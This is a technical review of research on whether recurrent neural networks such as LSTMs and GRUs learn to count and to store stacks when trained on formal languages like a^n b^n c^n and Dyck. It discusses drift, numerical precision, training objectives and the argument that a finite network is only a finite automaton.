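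They trained ten networks by gradient descent on the strings with n from 1 to 10. The networks handled every string up to n = 28 on average, and up to n = 52 at best. Training on n from 1 to 40 was enough for perfect results up to n = 500, the longest strings they tried. Gers and colleagues then replaced gradient descent with a Kalman filter, which adjusts the weights using information from all earlier steps as well as the current error. With n again limited to 10 in training, the average rose to 434 and the best to 2,743, and under another setting one network reached 10,000. Some runs with the filter never learned the training set at all. But the architecture and training strings were the same as before, so two cells are enough to count much further than the networks trained by gradient descent did, and the limit on those networks must come from the weights that gradient descent finds.

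Gers and colleagues also describe how the networks solved the task. In general, one cell counts up on each a and down on each b, and the other counts up on each b and down on each c. The step down is slightly larger than the step up, which lets the network detect when the numbers are equal. When a c arrives, the first cell empties. This solution is close to the two-counter machine for a^n b^n c^n, but they describe it in words, without plots or measurements of the cells.

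An unreviewed re-implementation, cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, gives similar figures with a different version of gradient descent. Training used n up to 10. Five three-cell networks reached between n = 18 and n = 29 on a^n b^n c^n, with a median of 24. Five two-cell networks did much better on a^n b^n, where the worst reached n = 65 and three reached n = 100, the largest value tested. The plots for the a^n b^n network show the value of one cell rising and falling linearly. Those for a^n b^n c^n are messier, and it is not clear that the network has two separate counters.

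Weiss and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, compared LSTMs with GRUs. Both kinds of network had one layer of ten dimensions and a classifier that gave a verdict at the end of the string. Weiss and colleagues trained them on correct and incorrect strings until they made no mistakes on a held-out set, then looked for the point at which they began to fail:

| Network | a^n b^n, trained to n = 100 | a^n b^n c^n, trained to n = 50 |
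|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Correct up to n = 256. Then rejects a^n b^n and accepts a^n b^(n+1). | Correct up to n = 100. Then also accepts a^n b^(n+1) c^n, and above n = 120 rejects a^n b^n c^n. |
| GRU | Accepts a^n b^(n+1) above n = 38 and a^n b^(n+2) above n = 97. Rejects a^n b^n above n = 198. | Accepts a^9 b^10 c^12. Rejects a^n b^n c^n above n = 63. |

The way the LSTM first fails on a^n b^n suggests that it is counting. It is off by exactly one, as a counter would be if small errors had added up to about half a step. We wouldn't expect this error from a network that had memorised the lengths in its training data.

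The GRU passed the held-out set but starts making mistakes well inside its training range. This is partly because Weiss and colleagues drew the number of a's and the number of b's in the incorrect strings independently. If all values up to 100 were equally likely, only about 1% of the incorrect strings had exactly one b too many. A network could therefore do very well on the held-out set without learning to distinguish n from n+1.

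Weiss and colleagues' final, harder test used 1,000 strings per language in which each letter's count was within two of a common n, with n up to 200 for a^n b^n and up to 150 for a^n b^n c^n. The LSTM scored 100% on the first language and 98.6% on the second, and the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. If the five possible offsets (−2 to 2) were equally likely, about 1 in 5 test strings belonged to the first language and 1 in 25 to the second. Rejecting every string would then have scored about 80% and 96%, so the GRU beat that baseline by only about 7 percentage points on a^n b^n and fell below it on a^n b^n c^n.

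Weiss and colleagues also plotted all ten dimensions of each network. They ran the a^n b^n LSTM on a^1000 b^1000, which has ten times as many of each letter as any training string. The network gives the wrong answer, but the plot clearly shows it counting. The LSTM trained on a^n b^n c^n has two cells that stand out as counters on a^100 b^100 c^100, as in the two-counter machine, although the counts are already slightly off. Some dimensions of the GRU trained on a^n b^n may be counting over a limited range, but they become erratic around the 1,750th symbol. The GRU trained on a^n b^n c^n is even harder to interpret.

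A messy plot of a network's activations is weak evidence that the network does not count. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* describes Elman networks that store counts indirectly, in paths through the state space that depend on small displacements. Plotting one dimension at a time could easily miss such a count.

### Counters that change direction many times

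Suzgun and colleagues tested whether networks could also learn dynamic counting, using Dyck-1, Shuffle-2 and Shuffle-6. They used small networks, with 3 hidden units for Dyck-1, 4 for Shuffle-2 and 8 for Shuffle-6, to prevent memorisation and make the plots readable. The training sets contained 10,000 different strings (30,000 for Shuffle-6) of 2 to 50 symbols. One test set of 5,000 new strings covered the same lengths, and another covered lengths from 52 to 100.

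Accepting a string only if every next-symbol prediction is right is a strict standard. If a network got 99.9% of its predictions right and its errors were independent, it would accept only about 90% of strings of length 100. These are the median scores over ten runs on the longer test set, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

| Language | Elman | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 7.19% (0.06–24.44) | 84.38% (67.68–95.58) | 100% (99.98–100) |
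| Shuffle-2 | 2.75% (0.54–25.58) | 93.12% (83.70–95.18) | 99.35% (96.84–99.98) |
| Shuffle-6 | 0.15% (0–0.64) | 85.14% (51.96–97.30) | 98.14% (82.92–99.72) |

On Dyck-1, nine of the ten LSTMs made no mistakes, and the tenth got one string wrong out of 5,000. The GRUs had a median of at least 99.8% on the shorter test set for all three languages, so their weakness only became clear on longer strings. The Elman networks did not even learn the training data, with a median of 47% on the Dyck-1 training strings. (All three kinds of network failed on Dyck-2.)

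The LSTM's scores are limited evidence that it counts, for two reasons. First, a balanced string of 100 symbols can't be more than 50 brackets deep, so a finite automaton with 51 depth states and a sink could pass the whole Dyck-1 test. Second, Suzgun and colleagues generated the Shuffle-2 strings from a Dyck-2 grammar. They set the target predictions according to the shuffle, but every string was properly nested, so no training or test string looked like `([)]`. A network with two separate counters would handle such strings correctly, but the scores don't show whether the trained networks would.

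The case for counting therefore depends more on what Suzgun and colleagues found inside the networks. They plotted the cell states of LSTMs that had reached full accuracy. In one trained on Shuffle-6, six of the eight cells closely followed the depths of the six kinds of bracket. The plots for Dyck-1 and Shuffle-2 looked similar.

In some cases, a cell had learned to count the total number of symbols in the input, which none of these languages requires because balance depends only on the depths. A plot showing that a cell tracks a count therefore does not prove by itself that the network uses that count.

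The smallest networks largely avoid this problem. An LSTM with one hidden unit learned Dyck-1, and one with two units learned Shuffle-2. A one-unit LSTM has a single memory cell, and its hidden state is a squashed and gated copy of that cell, so it has almost nowhere else to store the nesting depth. In the plot, the cell's value rises with each opening bracket and falls with each closing one.

### Training methods and harder negatives

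The 2002 results with the Kalman filter suggest that the training method affects how well a network counts. In *Investigating Backpropagation Alternatives when Learning to Dynamically Count with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mali, Ororbia and colleagues (2021) compared several training methods on the Dyck languages. Their main concern was generalisation to longer strings. The usual method, backpropagation through time, passes the error back through every step of the string. The most stable results came from an LSTM with second-order connections trained by sparse attentive backtracking, which passes the error back through a few selected earlier steps. In a second-order network, weights apply to products of input and state values, so each symbol in effect has its own matrix for updating the state. Mali and colleagues conclude that this combination emulates real-time counter machines.

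Dave and colleagues (2024) doubt that LSTMs learn to count reliably and argue that earlier tests were too easy. They trained LSTMs and second-order networks to classify strings of up to 40 symbols from eight counter and Dyck languages, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. They ran each setting ten times with different random seeds.

They made the incorrect strings in three ways. Some were random. Others were correct strings with edits to up to a quarter of their length. The hardest kept the overall structure of a correct string but broke its rule, as a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n does. Dave and colleagues also trained a second version of each network in which the recurrent weights stayed frozen at their random starting values and only the final classifier learned. On a^n b^n c^n, the mean scores were as follows, with the standard deviation over the ten runs:

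| Incorrect strings | LSTM, fully trained | LSTM, frozen | Second-order, fully trained | Second-order, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.28 ± 0.29 | 93.14 ± 2.53 | 99.27 ± 0.48 | 83.32 ± 0.03 |
| Edited | 90.17 ± 15.30 | 78.60 ± 1.54 | 97.27 ± 0.35 | 69.66 ± 0.03 |
| Same structure | 74.35 ± 13.23 | 74.48 ± 0.73 | 82.10 ± 3.30 | 69.85 ± 0.07 |

The first row is not evidence of counting, because a finite automaton that checked only the order of the letters would score close to 100%. A random string of more than 40 a's, b's and c's almost never has its letters in the right order. Edits often break the order too. Only the last row requires the network to compare numbers, and there the average trained LSTM did no better than one with frozen random recurrent weights. But results varied a lot between runs. The best trained LSTM scored 87.49%, against 75.64% for the best frozen one, so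 some runs did learn something useful.

Dave and colleagues argue that the second-order network lacks the mechanism for counting, yet its average score on the hardest strings is almost 8 points higher than the LSTM's. It also scored 98.40% on Dyck-6 but only 80.57% on Dyck-1 with edited strings, although recognising Dyck-6 requires everything that recognising Dyck-1 does and more. The network had 12 units for Dyck-6 and 2 for Dyck-1. Scores like these depend so much on the incorrect strings and the size of the network that they are weak evidence of whether it counts.

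The starting weights mattered less for the LSTM than the choice of incorrect strings. Dave and colleagues tried three ways of setting the starting weights on a^n b^n c^n d^n. The LSTM averaged between 93% and 99% with random incorrect strings, and between 68% and 79% with the hardest ones. Within each range, the averages differed by less than the spread between runs.

These LSTMs may have done so much worse than those of Weiss and colleagues, whose final test also used near misses, partly because they were tested much further beyond their training range. The limit of 40 symbols kept n to at most 13 in training, whereas the test went up to n = 166. Weiss and colleagues trained to n = 50 and tested to n = 150. The LSTMs that Gers and colleagues trained by gradient descent with n up to 10 were reliable only to n = 28 on average, so we would expect such networks to fail on most of the 2024 test.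 But Dave and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed steady across the test lengths. A counter that was right up to some n and wrong afterwards would not produce that pattern. If accuracy was also steady on the hardest strings, these LSTMs may never have learned to count.

In Dave and colleagues' plots of an LSTM trained on Dyck-1, the cell moves steadily in one direction during a run of opening brackets, as a counter should. When a closing bracket arrives, the count collapses, and the cell and the hidden state begin to mirror each other. The researchers attribute this to the classifier receiving only the hidden state, which means training doesn't directly reward a stable count in the cell.

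This seems to contradict the plots by Suzgun and colleagues, but the networks differed greatly in accuracy and were trained on different tasks. Suzgun and colleagues plotted networks with full accuracy, while the best Dyck-1 LSTM that Dave and colleagues trained with edited strings scored 85.95%. Predicting the next symbol gives the network feedback at every step on whether the depth is zero, whereas a classifier gets one label per string. Feedback at every step plausibly makes a counter easier to learn, although neither study varied the task while keeping everything else the same.

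LSTMs can thus learn to count well beyond their training range, but whether a given LSTM does so depends heavily on how it was trained. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting* (2022) reached a similar conclusion and described learning generalisable counting as an open problem.

### Nesting depth in natural text

Networks of two or three cells trained on artificial strings might count only because their task requires little else. In *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020) looked for counting in LSTMs with 100 to 1,000 cells that predicted the next word in *Wall Street Journal* articles. The articles came from the Penn Treebank, in which linguists have marked the phrases of each sentence. Shibata and colleagues trained LSTMs on text with these phrases shown as brackets, with or without the words and with or without labels such as "noun phrase", and another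 LSTM on the words alone.

With plain brackets, one cell followed the nesting depth almost perfectly. Its correlation with depth was 0.997 for brackets alone and 0.998 with the words included. For programs in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, it was 0.9995. The cell moved in steps of about 1 and ended every sentence near −2, so the network could detect the end of a sentence from this cell alone. Shibata and colleagues picked the most correlated of at least 100 cells, which makes some correlation likely by chance, but not one this close to 1.

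The counts were more spread out across cells when the brackets had labels. No single cell precisely tracked the depth of verb phrases, but a weighted sum of several cells did, with a correlation of 0.983 for labels alone and 0.995 with the words included. An LSTM can therefore hold a count that doesn't show up in plots of individual cells but can be recovered with a simple decoder.

In the LSTM trained on words alone, the correlation with depth was still positive but weaker. This is the most realistic case, and counting would be hardest here because the network has to infer from the words where each phrase begins and ends. With brackets in the input, it only has to add one for one symbol and subtract one for another. Even without brackets, the LSTM's gates were mostly close to saturated, the amount added to a cell was usually near −1, 0 or 1, and the cell values clustered around whole numbers.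 Its cells add and subtract in whole steps, but it is much less clear that they count phrase depth.

### Changing the count

These studies found a cell, or a sum of cells, that tracks the count. Weiss and colleagues and Suzgun and colleagues showed this with plots, and Shibata and colleagues with correlations. None of the experiments described here changes a counting cell and measures the effect on the answer. Merrill's test did add random noise, but to the whole state, so it shows how robust the count is but not where the network stores it.

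A simple, targeted test would be to change the counting cell directly. Suppose an LSTM trained on a^n b^n has read 20 a's, and its counting cell goes up by about 1 for each a. The experimenter adds 5 to that cell only, then lets the network read b's. If the network relies on the cell, it should now reject a^20 b^20 and accept a^20 b^25. If it still accepts a^20 b^20, the count, or at least a second copy of it, is stored elsewhere. If it accepts neither, the cell matters but does not act as a simple counter.

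For the one-unit LSTM that learned Dyck-1, the result of changing the cell's value is largely predictable without an experiment. The cell holds almost all of the network's memory, so setting it to the value it has at a greater depth should make the network continue as if it had read more opening brackets. The result is harder to predict in a ten-dimensional network, because the nine other cells could hold a copy of the count or correct the change. It is harder still in the LSTMs with up to 1,000 cells that Shibata and colleagues trained on newspaper text.

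## What finite precision and drift do to a learned counter

Most of the LSTMs described so far counted correctly well past the length of their training strings before making mistakes. Three limits could be responsible. Rounding occurs when a count is so large that adding 1 no longer changes the stored value. Output saturation occurs when the tanh between the memory cell and the rest of the network maps all large counts to almost the same value. Drift is the error that builds up when a counter's upward and downward steps are not exactly equal. These limits take effect at very different counts and cause different mistakes, so the mistakes are a clue to which limit a network has reached.

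### Rounding and output saturation

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant binary digits: 8 in bfloat16 (a 16-bit format designed for neural networks), 11 in the standard 16-bit format and 24 in the 32-bit format. In bfloat16, a cell can hold every whole number up to 2^8, or 256. The next, 257, needs nine digits, so the computer rounds 256 + 1 back to 256 and the cell stops rising.

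| Format | Adding 1 stops having an effect at | A gate rounds to exactly 1 if the weighted sum inside it is above about |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 256 | 6.2 |
| Standard 16-bit | 2,048 | 8.3 |
| 32-bit | 16,777,216 | 17.3 |

A cell stuck at 256 can still count down, because 255 fits into eight binary digits. It would therefore reject a^300 b^300 and accept a^300 b^256. On Dyck-1 the limit applies to nesting depth, so a long but shallow string would not reach it.

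Rounding can also help, as the last column of the table shows. In exact arithmetic a gate is always slightly below 1, but the computer stores it as exactly 1 once it is close enough. The one-cell LSTM traced earlier, with weights and biases of 20, would make its first mistake near n = 15,000 in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic its gates are exactly 1 and its steps exactly +1 and −1, so it counts without error up to 16,777,216. Lower precision makes exact steps easier to reach but reduces the highest count the cell can hold.

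Output saturation begins much earlier, at a count of about 10 in 32-bit arithmetic, but it does less harm. It interferes with comparing two large counts but not with testing for zero. The cell still holds the count, and the hidden state starts to reflect it again once enough b's have lowered the count.

In principle, a network can count to large numbers even if its whole state must pass through tanh. Dave and colleagues take −0.9 to 0.9 as the usable range of a unit and ten times the 32-bit precision near 1 as the smallest reliable change. That gives about 1.5 million distinguishable values, which they reduce by an unspecified safety factor. Trained GRUs start making errors before n reaches 40, so limited precision is not the cause.

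### Drift

Weiss and colleagues attribute the LSTM's mistakes to gates that are not fully saturated. As an illustration, they suggest a cell that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After a^n b^n, this cell holds 0.99n − 0.98n = 0.01n instead of 0. Suppose the network accepts if the cell ends between −0.49 and 0.49:

| n | Cell after a^n b^n | Cell after a^n b^(n+1) | Number of b's accepted |
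|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.88 | n |
| 49 | 0.49 | −0.49 | n or n+1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | −0.48 | n+1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 | n+1 |
| 148 | 1.48 | 0.50 | n+2 |

The network accepts a^n b^n up to n = 49, although at n = 49 it also accepts the string with one extra b. For larger n it rejects a^n b^n and accepts the string with one extra b, then later the string with two. Multiplying the step sizes and acceptance bounds by 100 gives a machine that adds 99 for each a, subtracts 98 for each b and accepts if the total ends anywhere from −49 to 49. The general counter machine allows steps and checks like these, so a counter with this kind of drift is still a counter machine, but it recognises a different language, in which there are about 1.01 times as many b's as a's.

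The same reasoning gives an estimate of the drift in a real network. Weiss and colleagues' a^n b^n LSTM first fails just above n = 256. If its decision boundary is half a step from zero, the average mismatch between its steps is 0.5/256, or about 0.002. Training required less accuracy than that, because a network with a mismatch of up to 0.005 can still classify every string up to n = 100 correctly.

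Their a^n b^n c^n LSTM fails at two points, which is enough to estimate the tolerance as well. It begins to accept a^n b^(n+1) c^n at about n = 100 and stops accepting a^n b^n c^n at about n = 120. If each b moves both counters too little by a small amount d, the extra b becomes acceptable when 1 − 100d equals the tolerance, and the correct string becomes unacceptable when 120d does. Solving for both gives a mismatch d of about 0.0045 and a tolerance of about 0.55. These values are plausible, but they assume a constant mismatch.

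The match between 256 and the rounding limit of bfloat16 is a coincidence, because a cell stuck at 256 would accept strings with too few b's, while this LSTM accepts strings with too many. Ordinary rounding errors can't explain the failure either. In 32-bit arithmetic, 512 updates to the cell at counts below 256 produce a total rounding error of less than 0.01, even if all the errors go in the same direction.

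A counter with equal steps still drifts if its forget gate is 1 − ε instead of 1, because every update then leaks a fraction ε of the current count. On a^n b^n, the counts before each update are 0, 1, …, n−1 on the way up and n, n−1, …, 1 on the way down. These add up to n², so the cell ends near −εn² (as long as n is well below 1/ε). A leak therefore does the most damage on deeply nested strings. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, also distinguish errors from unequal steps, which accumulate, from a leak, which is multiplied by the value of the counter.

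The one-cell LSTM with weights of 10 leaks about 0.000045 of its count at each step, which explains why it first fails at n = 100. Raising the weights to 20 makes the leak 22,000 times smaller but, in exact arithmetic, extends the range by a factor of only about 150, because the error grows with the square of n.

A leak makes the count reach zero too early, so the network accepts strings with too few b's. Weiss and colleagues' LSTM for a^n b^n instead accepted strings with too many b's, so unequal steps must have outweighed any leak in that network.

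In practice, then, drift limits how high a 32-bit network can count. It made this LSTM fail at a count about 65,000 times smaller than the rounding limit. In a network that stores its memory cells in bfloat16, rounding could easily cause failure before drift does.

### Why training stops short of exact counting

Even if saturated gates are enough for exact counting, training doesn't reliably produce them. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten one-cell LSTMs on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols. All ten accepted at least 99.8% of the test strings of 52 to 100 symbols, but none accepted any of the 100 test strings of 1,000 symbols. The first mistake on those longer strings came at symbol 917 on average. On 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most of the LSTMs failed shortly before the end,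 as they would if the count had leaked. A cursory inspection found saturation in only a few networks.

Networks with lower validation loss generally made their first mistake later, but training for 100 epochs instead of 30 brought no further benefit. This is probably partly because gradient descent moves a gate more and more slowly as it approaches 1. A gate with value g has a slope of g(1 − g), which is 0.25 at its steepest and only 0.000045 when its summed input is 10.

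#### Exact weights and the usual loss

Simpler networks, which have no gates to saturate, also don't learn to count exactly. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, studied a network whose state is a single number h. Each symbol multiplies h by a weight U, then adds a for an opening bracket or b for a closing one. They proved that two conditions, U = 1 and a = −b ≠ 0, are necessary and sufficient for h to be zero exactly when the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

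A few short strings are enough to prove that these conditions are necessary. The string `()` must end at zero, so b + Ua = 0. Both `(())` and `()()` must also end at zero, and subtracting their equations gives b − a = U(b − a). So either U = 1, which makes b = −a, or a = b. If a = b, the first equation gives U = −1, and then `((` also ends at zero, which it must not.

Networks trained on strings of 2, 4 or 8 symbols came closer to these conditions as the training strings got longer, but did not meet them. The networks without a bias term that were trained on strings of 8 symbols to detect whether opening brackets outnumbered closing ones classified every training string correctly, but their accuracy averaged 92.7% on strings of 50 symbols.

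The study of ReLU networks suggests that more training would not close the gap. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues varied U and the size of the upward step in small increments around the exact values. The exact network counted furthest, but it did not have the lowest squared error or cross-entropy. The researchers also trained networks that started from the exact weights, which classified all the 1,000-symbol Dyck-1 strings correctly before training. After training on Dyck-1, the networks classified an average of 1.2% of these strings correctly with squared error and 2.9% with cross-entropy, although they still classified at least 95% of the training strings correctly on average.

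One likely cause is that the depth is zero at only 5.5% of positions in the training data. A value of U slightly above 1 makes the counts at the other 94.5% larger, which makes the output more confident there. The trained networks did tend to have U above 1.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) ask the same question about the LSTM in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They built a three-cell LSTM by hand, with one cell holding the number of a's minus the number of b's. Weights of 127 saturate its gates. It predicts the next symbol of a^n b^n with the right probabilities, and they tested it up to n = 1,500.

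They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one, whose training strings went up to n = 21, was right up to n = 72. From n = 73 it began to accept a^n b^(n−1), and a plot shows its count dipping just below zero near the end of the string. The table compares the two networks, along with the best one trained without regularisation or early stopping (halting when the loss on held-out strings stops improving). The losses are the lowest values found in the area around each network:

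| | Hand-built | Best trained | Best without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 100% | 77.3% | 65.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

L1 and L2, shown here at the weakest setting, are standard penalties on the sum of the absolute or squared weights. They are meant to keep a network simple, but they also penalize a counter that needs large weights to saturate its gates. Cross-entropy alone is hardly better, since it barely distinguishes the exact network from the others.

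The slightly lower cross-entropy in the last column shows that the exact network is not at the minimum of the loss, but it doesn't show that the network at the minimum counts badly. A finite sample never has exactly the frequencies of the grammar that generated it, so a network could lower its loss by adjusting its output probabilities to match the sample, without changing its counter.

#### What description length changes

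The last row of the table uses another objective, minimum description length (MDL). This is the number of bits needed to encode the network plus the number needed to encode the data using the network. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode its numerator and denominator separately. A weight of 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.733, or 733/1000, takes 43. Under L2, the penalty for 127 is about 30,000 times larger than for 0.733. MDL therefore allows large weights but penalizes needlessly precise ones.

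On this measure, the hand-built LSTM scores better than the trained ones and has the lowest score among the nearby networks that Lan and colleagues sampled. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because they sampled along two random directions. A random change to the weights turns simple fractions into complicated ones, so almost any network with simple weights would score lowest in such a test, whether or not it counted exactly.

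Gradient descent cannot minimise description length, because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) had already trained small networks to minimise it, and proved that the resulting networks are correct for inputs of any length on languages including a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n. Training can therefore produce an exact counter, although these networks are not LSTMs trained in the usual way.

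Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extend the comparison to six languages. They start from an exact network and search for a better score with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the networks that score best. When it could change both the weights and the architecture, the results for a^n b^n and Dyck-2 were:

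| | a^n b^n: bits | a^n b^n: test loss above optimum | Dyck-2: bits | Dyck-2: test loss above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact network | 139 | 0.0% | 579 | 0.0% |
| MDL | 139 | 0.1% | 327 | 2.0% |
| L1 | 460 | 0.2% | 1,629 | 16.1% |
| L2 | 600 | 11.4% | 2,248 | 21.3% |
| No penalty | 430 | 13.0% | 1,757 | 12.5% |

MDL stays close to the exact solution and makes exact counting more likely, but doesn't guarantee it. On Dyck-2, it leads to a network that is shorter than the exact one and slightly wrong. This network takes 252 fewer bits to describe and needs only 9 more bits to encode the training data, so its total score is better. With about 30 times as much data, the exact network would score better.

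MDL's advantage also shrinks if the architecture is fixed. When only the weights could change, every method reached a test loss within 0.2% of the optimum on a^n b^n, and L2 did as well as MDL. In a separate experiment with gradient descent, Abudy and colleagues found that networks moved away from the exact solution and got worse, as the ReLU networks had.

The objective doesn't single out exact counters, but a better training method can get much closer to one than gradient descent usually does. The LSTMs trained with the Kalman filter minimised ordinary prediction error, and one of them counted to n = 2,743 after training on n up to 10. This suggests that Lan and colleagues go too far when they conclude in the 2024 paper that the objective is at fault and not the search.

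### Whether a finite network is only a finite automaton

Drift makes a trained network an inexact counter. A more radical objection is that it isn't a counter at all:

1. A computer stores the network's state in a fixed number of bits, B, so the network has at most 2^B states.
2. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol, and the verdict depends only on the final state.
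3. A machine like this is a DFA, so the network's accepted language is regular.
4. The language a^n b^n is not regular, so the network does not recognise it.
5. The network therefore contains no counter. The counter is only in the eye of the observer, who finds it a convenient summary of a finite table.

The first four steps are sound for any network that runs at fixed precision, including both the LSTM and the Elman network. Weiss and colleagues, however, call only the Elman network finite-state and say the LSTM can count without bound. Their distinction holds only in that an LSTM, unlike the Elman network, can use extra bits to count further with the same weights.

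The fifth step doesn't follow, because a DFA can also be a counter with a cap. A car's odometer, for example, has finitely many readings and still counts miles. The question is therefore which description is more informative about the network.

The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on a^n b^n has ten memory cells and ten hidden values, so at 32 bits each its state takes up 640 bits. The corresponding DFA could have up to 2^640 states, or about 5 × 10^192. It would predict every answer the network gives, including its mistakes, but its transition table would be too large to write down, and the only practical way to find its next state is to run the network. Most a's move the state up by one and most b's move it down by one, so shortening the table with this pattern would produce a description of a counter.

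A more useful comparison is with a DFA small enough to write down, such as the smallest one that is right up to n = 100, the end of the training range:

| | DFA with a cap of 100 | Ideal counter machine | Counter with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 202 states, 404 transitions | 3 control states, 6 transitions, 1 counter | the same, plus two step sizes and a tolerance |
| a^n b^n, n from 101 to 256 | wrongly predicts rejection | correct | correct |
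| a^n b^n just above 256 | correct | wrongly predicts acceptance | correct |
| a^n b^(n+1) just above 256 | wrongly predicts rejection | wrongly predicts rejection | correct |

The last two rows unfairly favor the drifting counter, because the estimate of its drift came from the failure at 256. A fairer test would be whether the network switches from accepting n+1 b's to accepting n+2 near n = 770, as it should if the mismatch stays at 0.002. Weiss and colleagues report only that the deviation keeps growing. Measuring the steps inside the network would be better still, because it would predict the first failure before anyone observed it.

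The descriptions also differ in what they imply about small disturbances. Nothing in the definition of a DFA makes state 20 closer to state 21 than to state 90. In a counting cell, neighbouring counts have nearby values, so a small error should change the answer by one b, as it did when the LSTM first failed.

A finite automaton is still the better description of some networks, such as one with a bfloat16 cell stuck at 256, a cap low enough to show up in ordinary tests, or one that never learned to count steadily. Dave and colleagues argue that recurrent networks "primarily operate as state machines", and they prove that a tanh network can handle a^n b^n c^n up to a bounded length as a state machine. Their argument fits their own Dyck-1 LSTM, whose count collapsed at the first closing bracket, but it fits less well where a cell keeps rising and falling in nearly equal steps far beyond the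 training range.

The ideal counter machine is the best description of the intended language. It also correctly describes the language the hand-built LSTM accepts, for any string that anyone is likely to test, because the gates are exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. It only approximates the language a trained LSTM accepts. Adding drift improves the approximation but requires a few more numbers, and these may vary, because with a leak the size of each step depends on the current count. Anyone who extracts a machine from such a network therefore has to decide whether to round steps like 0.99 and −0.98 to 1 and −1, which gives a machine for a^n b^n, or keep them, which gives a machine that makes the same mistakes as the network.

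## Whether a plain recurrent network holds a stack

For a counting language, we know what kind of machine to extract and are unsure only how exact its steps should be. For Dyck-2, the network may not contain the right kind of memory. A plain recurrent network, which has no external memory, has no stack in its equations, so if it uses one, it must have learned to implement it with ordinary units.

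Counters fail on Dyck-2 because they don't record order, so `([])` and `([)]` produce the same counts. A network can still predict many closing brackets correctly without a stack by combining the counters with a memory of the last few symbols. Straight after an opening bracket, the only closing bracket allowed is its partner. If only one kind of bracket is open, the counters show which kind has to close. This method can fail when a bracket has just closed and both kinds are still open. The prefixes `([()` and `[(()` both leave one round and one square bracket open, and both end in `()`, but the next closing bracket has to be `]` after `([()` and `)` after `[(()`. Remembering more symbols helps only if the balanced stretch is short enough for the unmatched opening bracket before it to still be in memory.

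### A stack in the digits of one number

In 1992, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed how to store a whole stack in one number between 0 and 1. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, use this encoding to build a recurrent network that simulates any deterministic pushdown automaton, meaning one that never has a choice of moves. The number g has one base-4 digit for each open bracket, with the top of the stack first. For Dyck-2, the digit 1 stands for a round bracket and 3 for a square one, and g is 0 when the stack is empty.

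To push a round bracket, the network replaces g by g/4 + 1/4. The division moves every digit one place to the right, and the addition puts a 1 in the gap. For a square bracket it adds 3/4 instead. To pop, it reverses the step, with 4g − 1 for a round bracket and 4g − 3 for a square one. On `([])` this gives:

| Symbol | Update | g | g in base 4 | Open brackets, top first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 0/4 + 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | round |
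| `[` | 0.25/4 + 3/4 | 0.8125 | 0.31 | square, round |
| `]` | 4 × 0.8125 − 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | round |
| `)` | 4 × 0.25 − 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

Opening the same brackets in the other order, `[(`, gives 0.4375, so the encoding preserves their order, which the counters do not. With a round bracket on top of the stack, g is at least 0.25 and below 0.5, and with a square one it is at least 0.75 and below 1. The network can therefore read the top easily by computing 4g − 2 and clipping the result to between 0 and 1, which gives exactly 0 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. The encoding uses base 4 to keep a gap between the two ranges. In base 2, with the digits 0 and 1, a round bracket on top of many square ones (0.0111…) would be almost the same number as a square bracket on top of many round ones (0.1000…).

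The network also has to choose between pushing, popping and doing nothing, using units that can add but not multiply. Bhattamishra and colleagues have it compute the result g of each operation, along with a switch c that is 1 for the right operation and 0 for the others. Clipping g + c − 1 to between 0 and 1 gives g if c is 1 and 0 if c is 0, so the three clipped values add up to the result of the right operation. The construction takes one step per input symbol, but each step passes through five layers.

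Numerical precision limits how deep a stack this code can hold. In binary, pushing round brackets gives 0.01, 0.0101, 0.010101 and so on, with two more digits for each push. The 24 significant digits of a 32-bit floating-point number are enough for 12 pushes. The 13th needs one digit too many, so the result is rounded back to its value after 12. The network would then treat 13 opening brackets followed by 12 closing ones as balanced. With square brackets, the 13th push rounds g up to exactly 1, and since 4 × 1 − 3 is also 1, the stack never empties again. A format that used all 32 bits for digits after the point would allow 16 pushes. As Bhattamishra and colleagues point out, a network with fixed precision can still read strings of any length in this way if the depth stays within the limit.

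Each pop also multiplies any error by 4, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after ten pops. The halving counter described earlier has the same problem, with a factor of 2. Trained networks can still learn codes of this kind on simple tasks. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, cite work by Whitney Tabor, André Grüning, and Christo Kirov and Robert Frank on networks that learned to copy strings or handle palindromes using a fractal encoding, similar to a binary expansion of the input. It is fractal because the top symbol determines which region of the state space the network is in, the next symbol determines which part of that region, and so on at smaller scales.

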